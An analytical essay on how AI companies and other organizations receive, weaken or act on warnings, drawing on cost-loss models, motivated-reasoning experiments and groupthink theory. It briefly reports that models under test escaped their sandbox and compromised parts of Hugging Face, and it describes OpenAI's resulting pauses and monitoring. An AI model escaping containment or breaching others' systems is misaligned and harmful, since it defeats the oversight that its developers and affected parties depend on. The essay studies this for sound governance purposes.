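# How organizations process unwelcome forecasts about AI and whether they act on them

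## What counts as a warning about AI, and what counts as acting on it

Organizations that build or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) regularly learn that something may go wrong. These warnings may come from outside critics, but they often come from the organizations' own tests, incident logs or employees. An organization that believes a warning may have to delay a product, pay for better security or drop a plan that its leaders have defended in public. Scholars have studied for decades how organizations handle such warnings, mostly in military intelligence, and there are now cases involving AI as well. The classic military intelligence cases include the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

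A warning is a message that a harm is likely enough to call for a decision now. It need not be certain or precise. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2025) distinguishes ambiguous warning, where the recipient knows that something is coming but not exactly what or when, from unambiguous warning, where the recipient knows what will happen, when and how. Copple argues that military planners tend to count on unambiguous warning, and that the confirmation they wait for is normally the attack itself. An unwelcome forecast is a prediction that, if believed, would require its recipient to give up money, time, standing or a cherished plan.

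Inside an AI company, a warning may have to pass several levels. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The document is a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. OpenAI's rival Anthropic has one called the Responsible Scaling Policy. These frameworks set thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which they require a safeguard, a delay or a halt. OpenAI's framework requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the "High" threshold before deploying it, and to have safeguards in place even during development for a model that reaches "Critical".

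Companies write these frameworks themselves and can revise them, though laws have begun to cover the same ground. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document showing how its practices align with a California statute on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Governments also receive warnings, some of them from the industry. In a policy statement, OpenAI quoted its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution".

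### Four kinds of warning

A forecast is a prediction about models that do not exist yet or events that have not happened. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) describes OpenAI's December 2025 announcement that it was assuming its new models could pose a "high" risk. The company had seen its models' success rate in capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into computer systems, rise from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to SC Media.

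A capability assessment measures what an existing model can do, including dangerous things. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Warnings can become more or less certain when they are retold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls the evidence "preliminary" and says the model "may" meet the threshold, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says the company determined that Astra presented a Critical risk.

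An incident signal is a past event that bears on what may happen next. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and had compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved in the incident, which Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts.

A staff objection is a warning from employees who think their organization is making a mistake. Some OpenAI employees thought one ChatGPT user's writings signaled possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the AI Incident Database. The leaders decided against it, and the company banned the account. On 10 February 2026, a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and injured at least 25, and police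 identified the user as the suspect. The employees' warning was about a person using AI and had little to do with the model's capabilities, but it went to the same leaders.

### The response scale

What a recipient does with a warning falls, roughly, into one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | What the recipient does |
|---|---|
| Acted on | Takes the measure the warning calls for, or one of similar strength, while it can still help |
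| Partly acted on | Takes a smaller or narrower measure and leaves the rest undone |
| Postponed | Grants that there is a question, puts off the decision and changes nothing of substance meanwhile |
| Weakened | Passes on, or decides on, a milder version of the warning: a lower probability, a narrower scope, softer words |
| Disregarded | Receives the warning and carries on as before, with or without giving reasons |

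OpenAI acted on the Hugging Face signal. It says it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then allowed the work to resume case by case. It also acted on its December forecast, at least to the extent that it trained models to handle harmful requests safely and set up an advisory council of security practitioners.

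The Astra assessment is harder to classify. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced these measures on 18 August. Some Astra training and evaluation continued under stricter security. According to Fortune, the company had committed in its framework to pausing development at the Critical threshold, and by that standard it partly acted on the warning. Axios took a similar view of OpenAI and Anthropic, writing that both were slowing some work, "but neither is stopping". A defender of OpenAI could answer that the evidence was preliminary and that a pause is meant to give a company time to install safeguards, which OpenAI was doing. The classification depends on what response one thinks the warning called for. The Tumbler Ridge objection is easier to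 classify. Staff asked the company to call the police and it banned the account instead, so it partly acted on the objection.

*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), a study of warnings in international security, gives clear examples of the other three outcomes. When the FBI telephoned the Democratic National Committee in 2015 to say that Russian hackers were in its network, the employee who took the call doubted that the caller was an FBI agent and wrote a brief, unalarming memo, which weakened the warning. The Obama administration later accepted that Russia was interfering in the election but, in the words of a Senate committee, debated courses of action "without truly taking one", which amounts to postponement. Before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers repeatedly warned their European Union colleagues, but officials disregarded them as hawks on Russia.

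### When a warning is worth acting on

The scale records what organizations did, not whether they were right to do it. Not acting on a warning isn't necessarily a failure, because the harm may have been too unlikely or too small, or the proposed measure too weak or too burdensome.

Weather forecasters decide when to warn using the cost-loss model, which dates from the 1920s. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain it through Aesop's fable. Running up the hill costs the villagers C, whether or not there is a wolf. If they stay at home and there is a wolf, they lose L. If the probability of a wolf is p, staying at home costs them pL on average, so the boy should cry out whenever p is greater than C/L. Roulston and Smith put the cost at $60 (six villagers for an hour at $10) and the loss at $600 (three sheep at $200), so the boy should raise the alarm whenever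 he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%.

The fable takes for granted that the villagers save every sheep. Few safety measures are that good, so the rule needs one more quantity, r, the share of the loss that the measure prevents. Without the measure the expected loss is pL. With it, the recipient pays C and still expects to lose p(1 − r)L. Subtract one from the other, and the measure is worth taking when

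p × L × r > C, or equivalently p > C / (L × r).

Suppose that delaying a model would cost a company $200 million and would halve a possible loss of $10 billion. If the loss occurs, the delay prevents $5 billion of it. The delay costs 4% of that amount, so the company should delay if the probability of the loss exceeds 4%.

Of warnings that give exactly a 4% chance of harm, 24 out of 25 are false alarms, meaning that no harm follows. Each of the 24 was as justified when given as the one that came true. Even a run of false alarms proves little. If the warnings are independent, the chance that ten in a row come to nothing is about 66%, and for 25 in a row it is still 36%. Better forecasting would not remove the problem, because even perfect probability forecasts would produce false alarms, as Roulston and Smith point out. The figure of 24 in 25 applies only to warnings right at the threshold.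 If a company acted on every warning above 4%, and the probabilities were spread evenly between 4% and 100%, about 48% would be false alarms.

A less disruptive precaution can be justified by a lower probability of harm. OpenAI's new monitoring system fits this principle, though the company may not have calculated the trade-off. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the flag is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. Pausing one run briefly disrupts little work. The monitoring itself is a larger burden, with an overhead that OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored.

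Delay raises the threshold for acting on a warning. A measure that would have halved the loss if taken in March may prevent only a tenth of it if taken in September, which in the example above moves the threshold from 4% to 20%. By postponing, a recipient can turn a warning that was well worth acting on when it arrived into one that no longer is.

The rule has serious limits when applied to AI. The value of p has to come from forecasts whose accuracy is disputed. The result also depends on whose losses L includes. A company that would bear only a tenth of the $10 billion loss, with the public bearing the rest, would wait until p passed 40% if it counted only its own losses. The rule also relies on averages, which are a poor guide when a single loss would be ruinous. The lecture notes for the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* caution that a small chance of catastrophe may never reach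 the cost-loss threshold, though a client who ignores it could be wiped out. The rule still helps locate disagreements. Someone who rejects a warning has to hold that p is low, that L is small, that the measure would not work or that it costs too much, and others can examine each of these claims.

Recipients do not always follow the rule, which changes when a sender should warn them. Roulston and Smith model an audience that heeds fewer warnings the more false alarms it has heard. In the simplest version, where responding costs far less than the possible loss, the sender should wait until the probability reaches about 58%, far above the cost-loss ratio. They note that Britain's Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. An organization that punishes false alarms should expect warnings to come late and only from people who are fairly sure.

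### Hindsight and selection

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was. This hindsight bias makes a warning that foretold a disaster look better than it did at the time. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Ikani cites, observed that people judge warnings by outcomes and forget that one can be "right for the wrong reasons and wrong for the right ones". The European officials who dismissed the warnings about Crimea were wrong, but so were most experts. On the eve of the Russian intervention, only 14% of 905 international relations scholars in a worldwide poll thought an annexation likely.

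The Tumbler Ridge case calls for the same caution. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive apologized after the shooting, and that the premier of British Columbia then called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". To judge the original decision, one would want to know how many other accounts had alarmed staff to a similar degree, and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone. Even without those figures, the company's rule for going to the police is open to some criticism. It required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, which is a demanding standard when reporting takes only a telephone call. But reporting users wrongly would harm some of them, and it is hard to say how much the police could have prevented.

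Selection also distorts the record of how organizations treat warnings. Suppose a company disregards 50 warnings, each with a 4% chance of coming true. Harm will follow about two of them. Investigators will find that managers ignored a correct warning in each of those cases, but they will have no harm to investigate in the other 48. Warnings that managers heeded are even harder to find. Ikani notes that scholars discuss intelligence successes much less often than failures, because successes are less visible and often stay classified. Ikani also quotes an earlier author's paradox that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms", because the recipient had time to avert the threat and nothing happened. Publicity can skew the record the other way, because a company has much more reason to announce a pause that makes it look responsible, as OpenAI did in August 2026, than to announce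 a warning it rejected.

A former US intelligence officer writes in The Cipher Brief that a decision-maker who acts on a warning that does not come true faces visible, personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a true one is spread across colleagues, predecessors and the institution. C is therefore larger for that individual than for the organization, and L is smaller.

### Warning success as a matter of degree

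If outcomes are a poor measure, the warning process can be graded instead. Ikani proposes grading it on three dimensions, each ranging from full success to complete failure. The analytical dimension is whether the analysts understood the threat accurately and in time. The process dimension is whether the warning reached people who could act on it, and the political dimension is how receptive those people were.

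The grades can differ within one case. Ikani rates the analysis of Russian interference in 2016 a full success, because US agencies identified the intruders early and correctly. The process is rated a significant failure, because about nine months passed between the FBI's first call and the Democratic committee's full cooperation, and the political response is rated as mixed. In the Crimea case, the process was a near success because the warnings reached the EU's foreign ministers, and the failure lay with the ministers. Calling either episode simply a failed warning would lead reformers to try to fix the wrong stage. All three of Ikani's main cases (the third is Britain and COVID-19) ended in a surprise, so they illustrate the typology but don't test it on warnings that worked.

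Analysts disagree about what the political dimension should require. For Ikani, decision-makers succeed if they seriously consider a warning, even if they then dismiss it, as long as they do so "on substance". By that standard the American warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 were a success, because the Biden administration fully accepted them, although the invasion went ahead. A writer in The Cipher Brief considers the same events a failure to convert warning into prevention, because governments imposed their most consequential sanctions and substantially increased lethal aid to Kyiv only after the invasion had begun. Under Ikani's standard, a recipient who weighed a warning and reasonably rejected it has not failed. But an organization that listens attentively to every warning and never changes course could also meet that standard, so a grade for receptivity cannot replace the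 response scale, which measures only what the recipient did.

Ikani's standard helps clarify the dispute over Tumbler Ridge. If OpenAI's leaders decided that their employees' concern did not meet the company's criterion for calling the police, they rejected the call on substance, and the dispute is about whether the criterion was too strict. In lawsuits described by Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, the plaintiffs allege instead that the company's global affairs team, under the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the warning failed in the political dimension, and that would be so even if nobody had been shot.

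## How having a stake in the answer changes what people believe

A company that considers a warning and rejects it on substance may have reasoned well. But the people who assess the warning usually stand to lose something if it is true, and a large literature examines how that affects their judgment. In motivated reasoning, people apply a looser standard to evidence when they want its conclusion to be true and a stricter one when they don't. This differs from lying because they end up believing the conclusion.

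In an influential paper, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argued that people cannot believe whatever they like, because they also want to think of themselves as objective. They draw the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Otherwise, they accept the unwelcome conclusion. But their search for a justification is biased. Someone who hopes to do well at university, for example, recalls past successes more readily than past failures, without noticing that a different hope would have brought different memories to mind.

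The search covers rules of inference as well as memories. Kunda describes an experiment by Ginossar and Trope, who used a well-known puzzle about a hit-and-run accident. A witness says that the car was green, and subjects also learn how likely it was to be green before anyone testified. Most people ignore this base rate. Subjects who had to answer as if they were the green car company's lawyer did use it, and when green cars were rare they gave much lower estimates. They had the right rule available and seem to have reached for it when it helped. (Kunda adds that they may simply have thought harder, which the design could not rule out.)

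Standards of proof can shift in the same way. Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one concluding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Each side found more fault with the methods of the study it disliked, citing problems such as small samples or missing controls. These are valid criticisms for a reviewer to raise, so one can detect the double standard only by looking at how the same reviewer treated a welcome result.

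Much of this could be innocent, because a person with good grounds for a belief should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it, whatever they want to be true. Kunda tried to rule this out by having men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men, who had presumably heard the same things about caffeine, showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risk as mild. Kunda concedes that prior beliefs could explain the results of most other studies of how people evaluate research, but argues that the few researchers who controlled for those beliefs got similar results.

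On this account, the bias has limits. In a later caffeine experiment, readers with a reason to disbelieve a study rated its methods as less sound than other readers did, but they still rated its strong points above its weak ones. Strong evidence should therefore leave less room for wishful judgment than weak evidence. An AI company's staff can argue at length about whether a capability assessment used realistic tasks, but they have much less to argue about when a model has broken out of its sandbox and into another company's systems. This may partly explain why OpenAI responded at once to its July 2026 incident.

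Asking people to be careful may not stop a stake in the answer from biasing them. Tetlock found that subjects who expected to justify their judgments to others made fewer errors of certain kinds, but only if they learned of this before they saw the evidence. Those errors came from haste, though, and Kunda suspected that when people also want a particular answer, trying to be accurate might make things worse, because thinking longer lets them build a better justification for it. As of 1990, nobody had seriously tested this idea.

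### Experiments with good and bad news

These studies compare people with each other, so they do not show how far anyone is from the right answer. For that, economists use Bayes' rule as a benchmark, since it specifies how much a given piece of evidence should change a probability. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, applied it to two traits people care about, intelligence and physical attractiveness. They ranked their subjects on each trait and asked them to estimate their probability of holding each of ten possible ranks, paying them for accuracy. The subjects then received several rounds of truthful feedback, either good or bad, and gave new probabilities after each one.

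After good news, subjects updated their beliefs nearly as Bayes' rule requires. After bad news they updated too little, and their answers became much less predictable. Some paid at the end to avoid learning their exact score. When the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so a low rank didn't reflect on anyone, good and bad news had the same effect.

Managers with years of feedback on their own work are a harder test of this effect. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied 239 managers in a chain of food and beverage stores. Every quarter the company ranked its managers against each other, sent them the full rankings and paid bonuses by rank. The median bonus was about 22% of base salary. The researchers asked managers to predict which fifth of the next ranking they would be in and offered about $22 for a correct answer. Of the managers,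 47% predicted too high a rank and 17% too low.

That result alone does not prove bias. Most managers could reasonably have expected a high rank if most had received mildly encouraging signs, and Huffman and colleagues could not statistically reject that possibility from the prediction errors. So they built a statistical model that used past rankings to predict the rank of each of the 77 managers with enough history. Of these managers, 48% were more optimistic than the model and 21% were more pessimistic. Managers with at least two years in the job were no more accurate than newer ones, with both groups predicting correctly about 35% of the time.

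The researchers also asked the managers to recall their rank in an earlier quarter, whose results they had received about two months before. Top performers remembered accurately, but the rest made large errors, mostly in their own favor. Managers who remembered their rank as better than it was also tended to make overly optimistic predictions. The Conversation's *Why are investors so cocky?* summarizes a similar finding among about 900 stock investors, who remembered their past investments as better than they had been.

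Participants in these studies had both money and pride at stake. Barron (2021), in *Belief Updating*, separated the two by giving people news that affected only their money. The 222 participants, in London and Berlin, knew that a computer had picked one of two urns. One held five blue balls and three red, and the other held five red and three blue. Participants knew the starting probability of each urn, saw five balls drawn one at a time with replacement, and stated a new probability after each draw. For some participants, the mostly blue urn was worth £10 and the mostly red one £0.10, so every blue ball was good news. For a control group, both urns were worth £0.10.

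Under Bayes' rule, each blue ball multiplies the odds of the mostly blue urn by 5/3 and each red ball divides them by 5/3. Starting from an even chance, one blue ball should therefore take a participant to 62.5% and one red ball to 37.5%. Someone who gave bad news half its proper weight would fall only to about 44% after a red ball. Barron estimated the weights people used and found them close to correct for both colors, whether or not £10 was at stake. None of the 45 comparisons between groups with the same information differed significantly at the 5% level, although about two would be expected to by chance. Participants hoping for £10 might have understated their chance of winning it as a kind of insurance, but Barron measured that tendency separately, and correcting for it did not change the result.

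The evidence is mixed on whether pride biases people's beliefs while money does not. Barron counts three economics papers in which people responded more to good news, three in which they responded more to bad news, and five, including Barron's own, with no asymmetry. Psychologists mostly report a stronger response to good news, though some of their colleagues dispute the methods. Barron also notes that the asymmetry Eil and Rao found appeared for beauty but not for IQ. Coutts compared news about the self, news about money and news in which no one had a stake, and found the same asymmetry in all three, which wishful thinking cannot explain in the last case.

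There is also some evidence that a financial stake can influence beliefs. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) cites an experiment by Mayraz in which people assigned to be buyers or sellers predicted a future price. Their predictions varied with whether they would gain from a high or low price, even though the experimenter paid them for accuracy. Barron sets such results aside because nobody can calculate the correct prediction.

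Because the experimental results conflict, a financial interest is not by itself a good reason to assume that a professional forecaster has misread clear data. The stakes in Barron's experiment were small, but Coutts raised them to $80 and it made no difference. Both amounts are far below what a shareholder in an AI company has at stake, so the experiments don't show how stakes that large affect beliefs.

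Forecasting AI also differs from guessing about urns because nobody knows how much a given test result should change the probability of a disaster. If Kunda is right, this should give people's wishes more influence over their beliefs, since they can justify almost any reading of the result. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiments don't clearly support it. Barron considered whether vague starting beliefs explain why studies disagree, and found that studies with vague starting beliefs also disagree with one another.

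I think the findings on managers apply most closely to a company judging the safety of its own model.

Their overconfidence was associated with errors of memory, which a forecaster cannot make in the same way if they have to consult a written record of past forecasts. Mutual fund managers may have a similar problem. According to a study by Choi and Lou that Bénabou cites, the managers traded more boldly on their own judgment after a good year but did not measurably pull back after a bad one.

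### When denial spreads

An organization of biased people may not itself be biased, since colleagues might correct each other. Bénabou's paper presents a mathematical model of when they will instead reinforce each other's biases.

In the model, several people share a project. Each decides whether to put in effort (e = 1) or not (e = 0), and effort costs c. Each person's eventual payoff is

θ[αe + (1 − α)ē],

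where ē is the average effort of the others. The value of the project, θ, is measured against the alternative of not pursuing it, and it is negative if carrying on does harm. The number α is the weight of a person's own effort, so 1 − α is the extent to which that person's fate lies in other people's hands.

Everyone receives the same news about θ, so nobody lacks information or copies a colleague who might know more. The model's results depend on people having to live with their expectations until the outcome arrives. Economists call the pleasure or dread of waiting anticipatory utility, and the parameter s is its weight. After bad news, a person can accept it and stop working, or go on believing that the news was good and keep working. The parameter m represents the burden of maintaining that belief, such as effort, stress or avoided conversations, and δ discounts the future.

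Suppose that s = 0.5, δ = 1, c = 1, α = 0.5 and m = 0.2, and that θ is 4 after good news and −2 after bad. Self-deception is also complete, so deniers have no doubts. The payoffs after bad news are as follows.

| | Colleagues accept the news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| A person who accepts it | 0 | −1.5 |
| A person who denies it | −0.2 | −1.2 |

If everyone accepts the news, nobody works and nobody loses anything. A lone denier loses 0.2 from the self-deception, 1 from the effort and another 1 on the project, and gains 2 from happily expecting a payoff of 4. The total is −0.2, so the denier would be better off accepting the news.

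If everyone else is in denial, a realist loses 1 from the damage their work does and another 0.5 from dreading that loss, for a total of −1.5. A denier loses 0.2 and 1 as before, and now also loses 2 on the project, but gains 2 from hope. The denier's total is −1.2, which is better than the realist's. Shared realism and shared denial are therefore both stable, although everyone is worse off in the group that denies.

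Denial costs a person 2.2 in either group, counting the self-deception, the effort and the loss that the effort causes. What changes is how much relief it brings. Among realists the alternative to hope is an expectation of zero. Among deniers it is the expectation of a loss that other people are busy creating. If d is the share of colleagues in denial, the gain from joining them is

−m − c + αθ(bad) + sθ(good) − s(1 − α)θ(bad)d,

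which in this case equals −0.2 + 0.5d. Denial becomes the better choice once more than 40% of colleagues are in denial.

The last term of the formula also shows when denial does not spread. If θ after bad news were 1 instead of −2, carrying on would still do some good, and the gain from denial would be 1.3 − 0.25d. Each person would still gain from denying the news, but would gain less as more of the others denied it. Everyone would end up with 1.8 instead of 0, because optimism would lead people to do useful work that none of them would find worthwhile alone. Bénabou calls this "group morale" and uses "groupthink" only for the harmful case.

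The numbers in the table fit the paper's equations, but they depend on a fairly narrow choice of s. Below 0.44, people stop denying bad news even among deniers, and above 0.55, they start denying it even among realists. The numbers also depend on the assumption that self-deception is complete. In Bénabou's main version, people know that they tend to forget bad news, so they never fully trust their own optimism. With the other numbers unchanged, denial and realism can then both persist only if good news was at least 90% likely beforehand. That describes a venture that has nearly always gone well, and Bénabou expects the problem mostly in new and complex technologies that usually pay off but occasionally end in disaster.

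Denial also does harm when the news is good, because people who know they would have suppressed bad news cannot be sure that the good news is real. Bénabou shows that, in the harmful case, the loss from this doubt always outweighs any comfort that denial brings, averaged over good times and bad. A group should therefore want to protect dissenters before the news arrives, even if all its members will want to silence them afterwards.

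Workers tend to adopt the leader's beliefs because the leader's mistakes mostly hurt workers more than workers' mistakes hurt the leader. Suppose a worker has the payoffs in the table and the leader is the only colleague whose effort matters. If the leader faces the facts, the worker does best to face them too. If the leader is in denial, bad decisions put the worker's job at risk, which makes the truth frightening and denial the better choice. The leader loses little from one worker's wasted effort, so has no comparable reason to adopt the worker's view. Bénabou proves that under such conditions a consistently realistic manager has realistic workers and a manager in full denial has workers in denial. Workers influence the manager only when both are partly in denial. The workers believe what they say, so these results don't depend on flattery or fear of the boss.

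### Denial inside an AI company

Nobody designed this model for AI, and Bénabou acknowledged that in 2013 there was no formal study of motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market. The supporting evidence came from case studies, many of them from finance. Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never sold, though they could have done so at nearly any point. Managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than comparable outsiders to buy a house at the peak of the bubble, which suggests they did not privately expect a crash. Analysts at the banks had estimated fairly accurately how a fall in house prices would affect their securities, but they gave such a fall a very low probability, even after prices had begun to drop.

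Employees of an AI company often hold shares in it, so a warning that would delay its main product threatens their savings as well as their plans. Barron's results are a reason not to put too much weight on the financial stake alone. The company's mission may matter more. Someone who joined to make AI safe, and then hears that the company's model is dangerous, has received bad news about their own judgment and work. That is closer to the news Eil and Rao's subjects resisted than to the draws from an urn in Barron's experiment.

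The model is harder to apply to AI companies because many people there believe that if they stopped, a less careful developer would build the same thing. θ compares carrying on with the alternative, so its value depends on whether this belief is true. If it is, carrying on after bad news may be better for everyone than stopping, and what looks like denial may be closer to morale. If it is false, θ is negative and the conditions for groupthink are in place. Staff would be confident in either case, so an outsider cannot tell which applies from their confidence.

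People also have more reason to deny a harm they can't escape. An Enron employee could have escaped by selling the stock and leaving, but resigning from an AI company would protect nobody from a global catastrophe caused by advanced AI. Bénabou counts global warming among the problems that encourage denial because a single person has little power over the outcome and can't escape it. By the same logic, regulators and the public have a motive to ignore the gravest AI risks even if they own no shares in AI companies.

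A survey comparing how large AI researchers at AI companies and those elsewhere think the risks are would not show whether the job changes people's beliefs. People who think the danger is small are presumably more willing to take such a job, so the groups could differ even if the job had changed no one's mind. Kunda had to deal with the same innocent explanation in another setting. A survey would be much more informative if it asked the same people before and after they joined, or before and after their shares became valuable.

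People who give warnings also have motives. A researcher whose career depends on AI being dangerous, or a critic who has publicly predicted disaster, would lose standing if the danger turned out to be small. Kunda's account covers them because it applies to any wish about the outcome. Bénabou sketches a version of the model in which people dislike disappointment so much that they prefer to discount good news, and a whole group can settle into what he calls "defensive pessimism", though he thinks this is less common in practice. Some critics add that companies also warn out of self-interest. Motives on both sides do not cancel out or show who is right, which is a reason to examine the evidence for a warning instead of the character of the person who gave it.

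### Leaders who state the risk and carry on

Some leaders of AI companies say openly that the risks are high, which is a more serious problem for any explanation based on disbelief. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. Their companies went on building more capable models, and this cannot be because these leaders have talked themselves into thinking that AI is safe.

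The cost-loss rule shows how someone can hold both positions. Take again the company that could delay a model at a cost of $200 million to reduce the risk of a $10 billion loss. If its leader thinks the loss has a 25% chance, the expected loss is $2.5 billion, and the delay is worthwhile if it would prevent more than 8% of that. A leader who expects rivals to carry on regardless may think it would prevent almost none. Anthropic has argued similarly that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. The argument may be right, though an extra competitor can also make a race more dangerous by pushing everyone to skimp on safety. A leader might also accept the risk because of the benefits of AI, or because the public would bear most of the loss.

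Still, motivated reasoning could have moved from one term of the rule to another. The belief that stopping would achieve nothing meets Kunda's conditions unusually well. It is welcome to anyone who wants to continue, and a dispassionate observer would find it plausible. No test of the company's own model could refute it, because it is about what other companies would do. A leader can also admit that AI in general is very dangerous, which delays no product, and still find fault with each particular warning. But OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 shows that leaders do sometimes make sacrifices in response to a specific result, even a preliminary one.

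An AI developer's claim to be more careful than its rivals deserves particular suspicion, because several companies can make it about each other and they cannot all be right. Kunda describes research by Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg on why most people consider themselves above average. The effect was strongest for vague traits such as sensitivity, which people could define by whatever they were good at. Carefulness is similarly vague. One company can take it to mean strict security, another slow releases and a third a large research team. Dunning and colleagues found that people rated themselves more modestly when they had to use a specific definition. A company that thinks it is more careful could likewise choose a definition in advance and score itself and its rivals on it.

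## How warnings are lost on the way to those who decide

In a large organization, the person who first notices a problem can seldom stop the work, so the warning has to go through other people to reach someone who can. Suppose it must go through five levels, and each passes it on intact 80% of the time. The chance that it reaches the top intact is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, even though no level has been especially careless. To get 80% of warnings through, each level would have to pass on nearly 96% of them.

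If each level of management passed on 80% of the warnings it received, 64% would get through two levels and 33% would get through five. Adding a second, independent route of five levels would raise the chance that at least one copy of a warning arrives from 33% to 55%. But routes inside one company are rarely independent. If a release date makes managers on both routes impatient, a warning that doesn't get through on one will often not get through on the other.

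A warning can also be weakened as it is passed up. The company in the earlier example should delay its model if the probability of the loss exceeds 4%. If an engineer puts the probability at 6%, and managers at each of five levels lower the figure they receive by a tenth, the chief executive hears 3.5% and, applying the rule correctly, wrongly decides not to delay.

Some filtering is necessary because leaders cannot read everything. Suppose that monitoring tools produce 1,000 alerts, ten of them real, and that two levels of staff each pass on 80% of the real alerts and 20% of the false ones. The leaders receive about 46 alerts, six of them real. The filtering removes about 950 false alerts, but also about four of the ten real ones.

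### Reluctance and silence

People hesitate to deliver bad news even when they did not cause it. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*, Rosen and Tesser (1970) had students take a telephone message asking another participant to call home about some news, which the caller described as good to some students and bad to others. Students who were told the news was bad were less likely to tell the participant what kind of news it was. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, from keeping mum about undesirable messages.

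In *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News* (1987), the psychologists Charles Bond and Evan Anderson had people tell a test-taker the result of an intelligence test. People took longer to report a failure than a success, but only when the test-taker could see them. This suggests that they were worried about how they looked to the test-taker. An employee with a warning has more to worry about, because the person receiving it may control the employee's pay and may have chosen the plan that the warning calls into question.

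Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational Silence*, argued that a whole workforce can learn to keep quiet. In their theory, the silence starts with managers who fear criticism, believe they know best, and think disagreement is unhealthy. These managers centralize decisions and give employees few ways to comment. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. The managers then hear few objections, which they can take as a sign that all is well.

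That paper offered a theory without new data. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) followed it with interviews of 40 employees in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. Of these, 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of a bad reputation, such as being seen as a complainer or troublemaker (30%). Another 27.5% feared damaging a relationship, 25% thought speaking up would make no difference and 22.5% feared punishment. The sample is too small to show how common silence is elsewhere, and someone who once kept quiet may have spoken up many other times. But punishment was not the most common fear, so a company's promise never to retaliate would address only part of the problem.

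### What summaries and boundaries remove

When people do report a problem, they usually pass on a conclusion and leave out most of the evidence. *Organizations* (March and Simon, 1958) calls this uncertainty absorption. For example, a model might fail most of a set of dangerous tasks, but some of the tasks ran on faulty equipment, and the testers think more attempts might have raised the score. The head of testing reports that the model is below the threshold, and the chief executive hears that it passed. Nobody has lied, and a company couldn't function if every report included all its evidence, but the chief executive can no longer tell how close the result was. Whoever wrote the summary has in effect made the decision, perhaps without knowing it.

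Information can also fail to pass from one part of an organization to another. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) introduced the term "structural secrecy" for how division of labor and hierarchy keep information from those who need it, without anyone hiding it. Unlike silence, it can occur even when everyone talks freely to their own colleagues.

A warning can be lost when the evidence for it is split among teams. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a group of models will break out of its test environment, and that each of three odd events is five times as likely if a breakout is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a team that sees one of the events should raise its estimate to about 5%. Someone who saw all three, and could treat them as independent, should raise it to about 56%. If three teams each see a different event, they can all reason correctly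 and still regard the danger as small.

Outsiders' warnings can stall in the same way. Yang Liang (2026), summarizing a New York Times investigation for the Chinese site DoNews, writes that a security nonprofit, the Objective-See Foundation, found a flaw that could expose users' ChatGPT conversations. The foundation reported it through OpenAI's official program in September 2026 and heard nothing for a long time. Then Patrick Wardle, who works at the foundation, contacted OpenAI's head of information security and acquaintances at the company, and the report reached the right engineers, who dealt with it. An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company acts immediately on flaws that independent researchers submit.

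### Managers who hear and do not respond

Some managers receive a warning in full and still don't act on it. Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014), in *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, studied managers at an oil and gas company and found that those who doubted their own competence asked for less input from staff. In a separate experiment, participants who were made to feel less capable as managers gave harsher ratings to an employee who spoke up and were less willing to use the employee's ideas.

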